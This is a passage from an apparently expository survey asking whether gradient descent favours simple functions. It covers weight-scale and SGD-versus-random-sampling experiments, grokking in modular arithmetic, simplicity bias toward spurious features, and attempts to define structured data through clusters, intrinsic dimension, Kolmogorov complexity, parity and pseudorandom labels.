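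Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units each for the seven-input task. They drew the initial weights with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ between 1 and 8, scaled for layer width. They trained each network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. Networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made many more errors on simple targets than those with $\sigma_w = 1$, and both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

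The large-weight networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This bias did not make simple functions much more likely overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. They found this nearly flat distribution at $\sigma_w = 1$.

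A slightly weaker preference for simplicity has a large effect. If a function's probability falls as $2^{-0.8K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$, the total probability at each level of complexity grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so functions 100 bits more complex are together about a million times as likely to appear.

Training did not correct this. In one comparison on the same target with 100 training examples, none of the 10,000 samples from the $\sigma_w = 1$ network had a complexity above about 70, while none from the $\sigma_w = 8$ network had a complexity below about 70. The large-weight networks typically ended at functions more complex than the target, although the target also fitted the data. This counts against the hypothesis as a general law, because gradient-based training on structured data did not find a simple function that the network could represent.

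The initial weights affect both the functions that a random draw produces and the path that training takes. In Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, the harm from larger starting weights arose during training, and the same could be true of the tanh networks.

Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained networks without training any. They multiplied the probability that a randomly sampled network has complexity $K$ by the probability that a function of that complexity fits $m$ training examples. They approximated the second probability as $(1-\epsilon_K)^m$, where $\epsilon_K$ is the error of the most accurate functions of complexity $K$. The predictions matched the main features of 1,000 training runs, for three targets, several training set sizes and two weight scales. But they cover only the complexity of the learned function, so they could miss differences between equally complex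 functions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), includes similar tests on photographs and digits. Fully connected tanh networks learned 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly. Larger initial weights and more layers both raised the test error. For MNIST, random networks with larger weights also had decision boundaries closer to the images. Networks with smaller weights had less of an advantage when half of the MNIST training labels were wrong. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the full prediction for tasks of this size. They also could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than usual, so they only tested the effect of weakening it.

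### Comparing SGD with random sampling function by function

Two methods can have the same average error and still find different functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares the functions themselves. Its main experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits, labelled even or odd, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The experiment identified each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions that fit the training set.

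Guess-and-check would take far too long on 10,000 digits, so the comparison used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks instead. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the network a Gaussian process. The covariances can be calculated from the architecture, and standard formulas then give the distribution of test outputs conditional on the training labels. In Bayesian terms, the distribution of random networks is the prior and this conditional distribution is the posterior.

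A million runs of SGD and a million samples from the Gaussian process mostly produced the same functions. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. Under either method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results, and the two methods' probabilities for a common function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The methods agreed similarly well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

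| Task | Error with gradient training | Error with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| MNIST, Adagrad, trained well past a perfect fit | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels random | 13.4% | 5.80% |

The two methods agree much less in the last row. The functions found by both still covered 99.3% of the random samples, but only 24.3% of the gradient-trained networks. Gradient training found nearly all the functions that random sampling often produced, along with many that random sampling almost never produced, and these extra functions made the average error worse. The paper attributes this to label noise, which makes the differences in probability between functions smaller and so gives other influences on training more effect. If gradient descent had a strong bias of its own towards simple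 functions, one might have expected that bias to help most in this case.

Training settings also mattered. With Adam and a different loss function, the error on MNIST was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. The paper treats such differences as secondary, and they are small compared with the 50% error of a random classifier. But a setting that can more than double the error matters to anyone building a classifier.

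The shortcut also makes agreement more likely, because it describes infinitely wide networks, whose hidden units do not learn new features, and the trained networks in the comparison were wide too. The agreement also depends on the assumed variance of the random weights. On the seven-input task, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a variant of SGD closely matched a Gaussian process with a large weight variance, but matched one with a smaller variance much less well. The weights of their SGD-trained networks had about a tenth of the variance used in their error bounds, and substituting the measured variance made the bounds worse than guessing. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling does, perhaps because it tends to reach flat minima.

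### Why guess-and-check needs tiny tasks

The 13.4% bound on MNIST error with 10,000 images implies that $\ln(1/P(S))$ is about 1,400, so a randomly drawn network fits all the labels with a probability of around $10^{-620}$. For a random labelling, the probability is typically no higher than $2^{-10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-3010}$. A random draw is therefore more than $10^{2000}$ times as likely to fit the true labels as a random labelling, but guess-and-check would still take far too long to find a network that fits the true labels.

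If randomly drawn networks produced every labelling equally often, one would fit a given two-class labelling of 16 examples, the number of digits in Peleg and Hein's training set, about once in 65,536 draws. Experiments with real guess-and-check therefore have to use very few examples. This seriously limits them, because the agreement between SGD and random sampling changes with the amount of data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, the agreement became much closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits. Results on a handful of images may not carry over to large datasets, whether they show agreement or disagreement.

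### A guarantee for networks drawn at random

Theory can cover sizes that experiments cannot. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a network whose weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded interval, subject only to fitting the training data to within a small tolerance. They call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule. The network has $W$ units in each of $D$ layers, and they assume that a smaller network, with $w$ units in each of $d$ layers, can compute the true function almost exactly. Apart from logarithms and constants, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than the tolerance is then, with high probability, at most

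$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

The proof counts the ways the large network can contain the small one. Suppose the small network has 3 layers of 10 units each, and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000 units each. Ten units in every layer of the large network have to compute the small network's function and take almost no input from the other 990. This restricts about 10 × 1,000 weights per layer, and the other 99% can take nearly any value. The correct function therefore occupies a far larger share of weight space than it would if every weight had to be right, and the argument about $p$ from the start of the section applies. Because the weights vary continuously, a small error in one layer can grow in the next, which adds the factor $d$.

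In this example, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the network has about 9 million weights. The guarantee thus depends mostly on the size of the smallest explanation that fits the data. Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a fixed list of values.

The bound still grows with the width $W$, so it doesn't explain why wider networks trained by gradient methods had lower test error in Neyshabur's experiments. It also weakens quickly with label noise. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound for suitably deep networks is of order $W\epsilon$. For a network 1,000 units wide, even one wrong label in 1,000 makes the bound vacuous.

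### Architectures without the preference

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines whether random sampling would also favour low-rank solutions in matrix completion. A short calculation suggests that this depends on the shape of the network.

Each entry in the product of two random matrices, one $d \times k$ and the other $k \times d$, is a sum of $k$ random terms. If the matrices have independent entries centred on zero, the suitably scaled entries of the product become independent Gaussian numbers as the inner width $k$ grows. The observed entries then give no information about the hidden ones, so guess-and-check would fit the observed entries and fill in the rest with noise, however simple the true matrix is.

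Adding more factors, by contrast, pushes a random product towards low rank. In a long product of 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller one typically doubles with each factor. After ten factors it is around 1,000, so the product is nearly rank 1 before any data are involved. Random sampling can therefore favour low rank in deep products but not in wide, shallow ones.

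The choice of activation function can remove the preference too. Consider a very wide network with one hidden layer of units that compute $\cos(w \cdot x + b)$, where the entries of $w$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $b$ is a random angle. With random output weights centred on zero, the correlation between the network's outputs at inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$e^{-\sigma^2 \|x - x'\|^2/2}$$

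On the seven-input task, neighbouring inputs differ in one place, so the squared distance between them is 1. At $\sigma = 0.3$ their outputs have a correlation of 0.96, and the network tends to give them the same label. At $\sigma = 3$ the correlation is 0.01, so the labels are almost independent and the $2^{128}$ functions are all about equally likely. Random sampling therefore favours simple functions only for some combinations of architecture and weight scale.

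### What is left for gradient descent to explain

Some of gradient descent's biases affect the weights without changing the function. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used noisy examples to train a model to output its input unchanged. The model multiplies its input by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so every pair with $ab = 1$ computes the same function. SGD quickly reached such a pair, then drifted until both numbers were close to 1 or both were close to −1. A bias towards certain weights is therefore not by itself evidence of a bias towards simple functions.

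The sampling experiments suggest that, for ordinary ReLU networks on clean data, most of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture and the scale of the weights. The structure of the data still matters, as the original hypothesis claimed. Random weights often produce simple functions, but training can succeed with one of them only if it fits the labels, which is possible for structured data but not for random labels.

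Gradient descent has a smaller role on this account. It makes the search feasible, since $10^{620}$ random draws would take too long, and its settings change the error enough to matter in practice. Its role is larger where random weights do not favour useful solutions, as in wide matrix factorisations, but it does not always make up for this lack, as the tanh networks with large weights show.

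## Structured data on which training ends in a complex or wrong solution

The tanh networks with large weights started from random settings that already favoured complex functions. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately created a worse start by training image networks on random labels first. They then trained the networks on the true labels to find out whether SGD would still reach a simple function.

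### Starting from memorised noise

The starting weights came from a network trained on altered copies of the training images until it fitted them. Each image was copied several times, and each copy had a random subset of its pixels blanked out and was given its own random class. Training then continued on the original images with their true labels, so the noise could affect the outcome only through the starting weights.

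With plain SGD, the networks fitted the true labels perfectly whether they started from the usual random weights or from weights already trained on random labels. On new images, however, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the weights trained on random labels. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four architectures on four image datasets, and test accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points. The drop was larger with more randomly labelled copies of the images.

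The table gives the 18-layer network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was essentially 100% throughout.

| Training on the true labels | Usual random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With random crops and flips | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Low test accuracy does not prove that a function is complex, but in two dimensions the decision boundary can be seen directly. Liu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on two well-separated clusters of 50 points in the plane. When SGD started from random weights, it found a boundary close to the one with the largest margin. When it started from weights trained on random labels, it kept a winding boundary that passed close to several points, although a straight line would have separated the clusters.

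This refutes the hypothesis as a general law, because gradient descent ended in a complicated function on data that a very simple one would have fitted. It doesn't refute the hypothesis for networks that start from the usual random weights, since even plain SGD did reasonably well from those.

The bad solutions were close to where training began. Relative to the size of its final weights, the 18-layer network moved 0.95 when training started from the usual initialization, but only 0.21 when it started from weights that fitted random labels. Plain SGD found an exact fit near its starting point, much as gradient descent does in a linear model.

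Mao and colleagues had found that networks whose starting weights came from training on random labels soon joined the same path as the other networks. The two results may be compatible, because Mao and colleagues' main map compared predictions on the training images, where all networks that fit the data perfectly make the same predictions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more to the success of large networks than researchers had assumed. Weight decay and altered images undid most of the damage, but so did momentum, which is not a penalty on complexity. Momentum adds 90% of the previous step to each new one, which makes steps up to ten times as long when their direction stays the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that unusually large steps might let SGD escape a bad start. Their results show that plain SGD with ordinary steps can fail, but not that only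 a penalty can prevent this failure.

### Modular addition

Networks can also memorise when they start from ordinary random weights and the data contain no noise. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 113$, 100 + 50 gives 37. The full addition table has $113^2 = 12{,}769$ entries. A network trains on some of them and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 lies between 6 and 8.

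In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps. They called this late generalisation "grokking". With more training data, accuracy on the training and held-out data rose together. On another table, when the training set was close to the smallest that worked, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the delay before the network generalised by 40–50%.

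The network failed to generalise on some equally regular tables. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the entries. Power and colleagues say the resulting networks memorised the training set without finding any real pattern. The formula is short, so training is not guaranteed to find a simple function in the time available even when the data has a short description.

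### The rule that replaces the lookup table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113.

The network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $2\pi ka/113$ for some whole number $k$. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the sum wraps around by itself when it passes 113. The network combines the angles using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by a weighted sum of

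$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single value of $k$ would leave the runner-up almost level, at 0.998. With five values weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

A lookup table would be much longer than this rule. Storing the roughly 3,830 training answers at 6.8 bits each would take about 26,000 bits and wouldn't help with any other pair. The rule needs only the formula and five small numbers, and it covers every pair. The network follows this rule closely but not perfectly. A weighted sum of the cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores, and deleting everything outside the five frequencies reduced its loss by 70%.

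Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network performed during training using only these five frequencies and using only the others. The network memorised its training set in the first 1,400 steps. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the circular mechanism gradually formed while test loss barely changed. The memorised part disappeared by about step 14,000, and test accuracy jumped. For thousands of steps, the network contained both a general rule and a lookup table, and the table caused errors on new pairs.

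This order is the reverse of what Nakkiran and colleagues saw on photographs, where SGD learned a nearly linear function first. The input encoding seems to affect the order. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual encoding, which gives every number its own input unit, with random 14-digit binary codes. Memorisation became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation. The addition rule was the same, so its regularity alone does not determine whether a network memorises first.

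### Complexity over the course of training

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, 2024) measured learned complexity throughout training by compressing the network. Ordinary compression of the weights shows almost no change, because random digits left from the starting weights take up most of the file. They therefore rounded the weights and lowered the rank of each weight matrix as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed tolerance. They then compressed the result with a standard program and used the file size as the measure of complexity.

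On four modular operations, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training data, then fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised. The pattern held for several tolerances. The files were still too large to give an informative guarantee on error, so the measure tracks changes in complexity better than its absolute level.

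DeMoss and colleagues trained the regularised networks in their main experiment with weight decay, added noise and a penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices. Their complexity measure exploits low rank, so it will fall when training rewards low rank. They also tried a measure based on rounding alone. It rose and fell in a similar way for these networks, but did not show the pattern for addition and subtraction when weight decay was the only regulariser. The fall in complexity is therefore better established for their combination of regularisers than for weight decay alone.

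### Weight decay and the size of the starting weights

The delay between fitting the training data and generalising depends heavily on the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) report in *Omnigrok* that training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network with large starting weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise much later, when weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. By controlling the size of the weights, they produced this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, on images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

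If the weights start at $\alpha$ times their ordinary size and decay at rate $\lambda$, they shrink as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ and return to ordinary size after a time of

$$\frac{\log \alpha}{\lambda}$$

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites the same dependence for the time at which a network stops behaving like a fixed linear model and begins to maximise its margin. Halving the weight decay or squaring $\alpha$ doubles this time.

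Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the weights must shrink to a particular size for a network to generalise. They held the overall size of the weights fixed by rescaling them after every training step. Networks generalised at every size in the main range tested, but the time this took roughly doubled with each increase equal to 10% of the size at which grokking normally occurs. This preprint from a small group studied mainly modular addition, and the effect changed in networks that normalise their internal signals.

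A network that is slow to generalise can still be a lookup table when training stops. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained the same small network 7,560 times on addition modulo 23, with identical starting weights and training pairs, varying only the learning rate and weight decay. Some runs generalised, some memorised the training set, some fitted it and then lost the fit, and some never fitted it. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay and in 90% with a decay of 0.1. It never learned with a decay of 1.0, because the penalty was too strong.

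Musat (2025) proves in *The Geometry of Grokking* that, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay, training after the network fits the data minimises the size of the weights among all exact fits. When a network stops using its lookup table this way, weight decay drives the change, so the change is poor evidence for an implicit bias of gradient descent.

### Grokking without a penalty

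Reports seem to conflict on whether grokking needs regularisation. Power and colleagues saw grokking in the long run that used Adam with no weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues saw none in their networks without some form of regularisation. Prieto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to training set size and rounding errors.

As on separable data, a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient soon points mostly in this direction. The scores grow until rounding erases the difference between a very confident prediction and a perfect one. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a wrong answer whose score is about 17 below the right one adds nothing to the computed softmax sum. Once every wrong answer for an example is that far below, its loss becomes exactly zero, as does the part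 of the gradient that comes from the right answer, and learning stalls. Smaller training sets are easier to fit, so networks trained on them reach this point sooner, sometimes before they begin to generalise.

More precise arithmetic let the networks progress further before stalling. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew. In another experiment, networks generalised without the long delay when the researchers removed the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights.

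Grokking can therefore occur without a penalty on the weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a theoretical model. But the new loss function changes the direction in which gradient descent moves, as well as repairing the arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues measured accuracy and weight size, not description length. By weight size, these networks became more complex as they generalised.

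Modular arithmetic is a counterexample to the claim that regular data are enough for a finite training run to end in a simple function. It is consistent with the weaker claim that gradient descent can eventually replace a memorised solution with a simple rule, given enough data and suitable training settings. A network that looks stuck on a memorised solution may only need more training time.

### When the simple function uses the wrong feature

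Even when training finds a simple function, it may rely on the wrong property of the data. A classifier that told swans from bears by colour alone would be right about most photographs but fail on polar bears. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label. They counted a feature as simpler if its best decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces.

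One dataset had 50 features. The first separated the classes at a single threshold. Each of the other 49 arranged them in five alternating bands, which take four thresholds to separate. Any one feature was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, breaking its connection with the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on its predictions. The same happened with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

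The effect also occurs with images. In one dataset, each example in the first class was a handwritten zero stacked on a photograph of a car, and each example in the second was a handwritten one stacked on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks trained on this dataset relied entirely on the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

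Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simpler feature when its training data contain one linear feature, one three-band feature and otherwise pure noise. The weights on the banded feature barely move from their starting values. This is probably because the banded feature averages zero in both classes if one class occupies the middle band and the other is split evenly between the outer two. Early in training, when all examples affect the weights about equally, the banded feature's contributions to the gradient cancel while the linear feature's add up. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined this reliance on simple features rigorously for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), since "feature" has a clear meaning mainly in datasets built for the purpose.

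Reliance on one feature makes a network fragile. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all $d$ features would have a margin that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker would have to alter many features to change its answer. The trained networks had a small margin that did not grow with $d$. For the stacked images, applying the same small change to every image could ruin the predictions, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit. Maximising the margin would have favoured using all the features, so margin maximisation does not describe the solutions these networks reached.

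The preference for the simple feature can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each of the other features, arranged in seven bands, always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%.

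These networks also classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, more than the simple feature alone allows. They had probably supplemented that feature by memorising many of the exceptions one by one, even though a single banded feature would have classified every example correctly.

Regularisation repaired the damage from random labels, but weight decay, dropout, averaging several independently trained networks and training on deliberately altered inputs all failed to stop networks from relying on the simplest feature. Shah and colleagues' experiments support the claim that gradient descent favours simple functions, at least when simplicity means few straight pieces, but they refute the assumption that the simple function it finds is the accurate or intended one. If every bear in the training photographs is brown, a rule about colour and a rule about shape fit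 the data equally well, and a preference for simplicity may select the rule about colour.

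## Attempts to define the patterns typical of real data

A preference for simple functions helps only on problems whose right answer is simple, and most conceivable problems are not like that. Take a finite set of inputs $X$ and all $2^{|X|}$ ways of labelling them with 0 or 1. A learner $A$ sees the labels on a training set $S$ and returns a classifier. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert proved in 1996, states that for every learner

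$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_{f} \text{acc}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\text{acc}(A,f)$ is the accuracy on inputs outside $S$ when the true labeling is $f$. To prove it, choose an unseen input and pair each labeling with the one that differs from it only there. Both members of a pair give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for exactly one of them.

The theorem gives every labeling equal weight. Goldblum and colleagues point out that someone who assumed this would still consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next after seeing a million 1s in a row. They also prove a version that covers the training data. On $n$ random labels, no classifier with a description much shorter than $n$ bits can do appreciably better than guessing. With a million two-class labels and a 10,000-bit classifier, the average loss is almost certainly at least 0.686, compared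 with 0.693 for guessing.

The hypothesis that gradient descent finds simple functions on structured data has no definite meaning until someone defines which labelings count as structured, without referring to what networks learn. Snyder and Vishwanath note that any assumption about structure must at least exclude random labels with high probability. They call it "completely unclear" how to define typical patterns unambiguously, so they ordered their datasets by inclusion. That method cannot compare handwritten digits with film reviews, because neither dataset contains the other.

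To support the hypothesis, a definition must describe something researchers can measure on a real dataset, account for the labels as well as the inputs, and let them predict before training how complex the learned function will be.

### Separated clusters

People write the digit 1 in a few styles, such as an upright stroke or a slanted one. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, formalize this pattern in their definition of structured data. Each of $k$ classes consists of $l$ clusters. Clusters from different classes are at least $\delta$ apart, and no cluster is wider than $\delta/(8l)$. With five clusters per class, the gap between classes must be at least 40 times the width of any cluster. Clusters of the same class may lie close together, and the classes need not be linearly separable.

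They prove that SGD then reaches any chosen error on new data in a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one trained hidden layer. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in $k$, $l$, $1/\delta$ and the inverse of the target error, and does not depend on the input dimension. In a very wide network, each unit's weights hardly move, so few units switch on or off for any given example. Training therefore behaves almost as if those on/off states were fixed, which makes it possible to analyse.

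The theorem also covers arbitrary labels if each training example counts as its own cluster. With a wide enough network, SGD can then fit any labels, but it needs more steps and may move the weights further from their starting point. When the data have few clusters, the weights stay close to where they started, so their change is easy to compress. The definition thus involves the labels and predicts that less structured data lead to more complex solutions. The guarantee on accuracy is weaker evidence, because a nearest-neighbour classifier would also be right on every new input once each cluster contained one training example.

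The definition excludes some very simple rules. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits and the label is 1 when more than half of the bits are 1. If each bit is written as +1 or −1 and the inputs are scaled to length 1, as the theorem requires, any two different inputs are at least 0.45 apart. A cluster containing two inputs would need a gap of at least 3.6 from the other class, but points at length 1 are at most 2 apart. Each input must therefore be its own cluster, as with random labels, even though a linear classifier can compute this rule. Photographs do not meet the condition either, since the image closest in raw pixels to a picture of a cat often does not show a cat.

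### Few dimensions and hidden coordinates

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. A thread coiled up in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it extends in three directions. Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, because it determines how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point roughly quadruples the number of neighbours within it, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies that number by about $2^m$.

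Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this idea in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet at between 26 and 43, although each photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers, and their estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were lower. They also trained networks on artificial images whose dimension they could control, and found that the networks needed fewer examples when the dimension was lower.

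Intrinsic dimension can be measured, but it does not depend on the labels. It stays the same when the labels are random, so it cannot be used to predict that networks will learn more complex functions from random labels. Spectral decay and data shatterability have the same weakness.

The hidden-manifold model of Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) adds labels. It generates each input from a short vector $c$ of $D$ hidden coordinates:

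$$x = f\left(\frac{Fc}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad y = g(w \cdot c)$$

The matrix $F$ spreads the hidden coordinates over many inputs, and the function $f$ bends the resulting surface. The label depends only on the hidden coordinates. Goldt and colleagues use the model to calculate how networks learn from structured inputs, a calculation that is much harder for photographs.

Defining structured data as data whose labels depend only on position on such a surface would exclude almost nothing, because if every input has its own position, even random labels fit the definition. The model restricts the labels through the form of $g$, which is a simple function of a weighted sum. For real photographs, nobody knows the hidden coordinates or the function that turns them into labels, so the model is better suited to producing structured data than to recognising it.

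### Short descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity applies to any data. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. Changing the language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. For a dataset with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, the relevant quantity is $K(Y|X)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ when given $X$.

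No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, but any successful compression gives an upper bound. Goldblum and colleagues compress labels with a trained classifier $p$. Its predicted probabilities make likely labels cheap to encode, and the classifier itself has to be described too:

$$\frac{K(Y|X)}{n} \le \frac{\text{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n}$$

CE is the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on the dataset, and $c$ is a small constant. Storing 50,000 labels from ten classes directly takes 3.32 bits per label. A classifier with a loss of 0.7 reduces this to 1.01 bits, which saves about 116,000 bits in total. The labels are therefore compressible if describing the classifier takes fewer bits than that.

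Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 well enough to reject the hypothesis that they were drawn uniformly at random. Most of the tables they tried, from varied fields, were also compressible. They then arranged the columns of such tables as pixels and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Convolutional networks are designed to detect local patterns, which these images lack, yet the networks generalised well, and description-length bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that real datasets from unrelated fields share a bias towards low complexity. However, published datasets are a selected sample, since few people share data from which nothing can be learned.

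This definition covers the labels, and compression makes it partly measurable. But a dataset may be simple even if a network fails to compress it, because there may be a short program that training cannot find.

### Three rules with short programs

There are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, so listing all the labels for one rule takes about a million bits. Each rule in the table has a far shorter program. Majority vote is the rule already described. In the parity rule, the label is 1 when an odd number of ten particular bits are 1, and the learner is not given the positions of those bits. In the last rule, a pseudorandom generator expands a secret 128-bit seed into about a million bits, and each input, read as a binary number, gives the position of its label among them.

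| | Majority vote | Parity of ten hidden bits | Pseudorandom labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed besides a fixed program | 0 | 18 | 128 |
| How often a single input bit matches the label | 58.8% | 50% | about 50% |
| Result of gradient descent | learns it easily | struggles | should only guess on new inputs |

When the label is the majority vote of 20 bits, each bit has a correlation of about 0.18 with the label. Chance correlations in $n$ examples are around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.05 for 400 examples, so a few hundred examples are enough to detect the signal. Gradient descent can raise the weights on all 20 bits together, and the weighted sum of the bits then gives the label.

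Parity offers no such start. Flipping any one of the ten bits reverses the label, so a group of bits that omits even one of them is useless for prediction. With squared loss, the labels affect the gradient for a weight only through the correlation between the label and $g(x)$, the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten bits out of 20, and the resulting parities are uncorrelated with one another. If $g$ has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all these parities therefore add up to at most 1. For a typical choice of hidden bits, the correlation is at most about $1/\sqrt{184{,}756}$, or 1/430. Chance correlations in 10,000 examples are around 1/100, large enough to hide the signal. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) makes an argument of this kind.

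The difficulty depends on the learning method. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, with 20 unknowns that record which bits belong to the hidden set. Slightly more than 20 examples usually determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination can then solve for them. Lack of memory can also make parity hard. Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of input bits needs exponentially many examples, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. But for 20 input bits that square is 400, and even a small network stores far more than 400 bits.

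No efficient learner should be able to generalize from pseudorandom labels. A generator is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. If a network trained on 10,000 of the labels could predict the others noticeably better than chance, anyone could use the training run to distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which would contradict the definition.

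A large network can still memorise the training labels, but the same argument limits how simple the resulting function can look. If its compressed size, or any other measure that a computer can calculate quickly, were noticeably lower than for random labels, that measure could be used to distinguish the generator's labels from random ones. By any such measure, gradient descent therefore learns a function as complex as the one it learns from noise, even though a short program with a 128-bit seed produces the data. If "structured" means "having a short description", the hypothesis is false, assuming that pseudorandom generators exist.

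### Small parts and staircases

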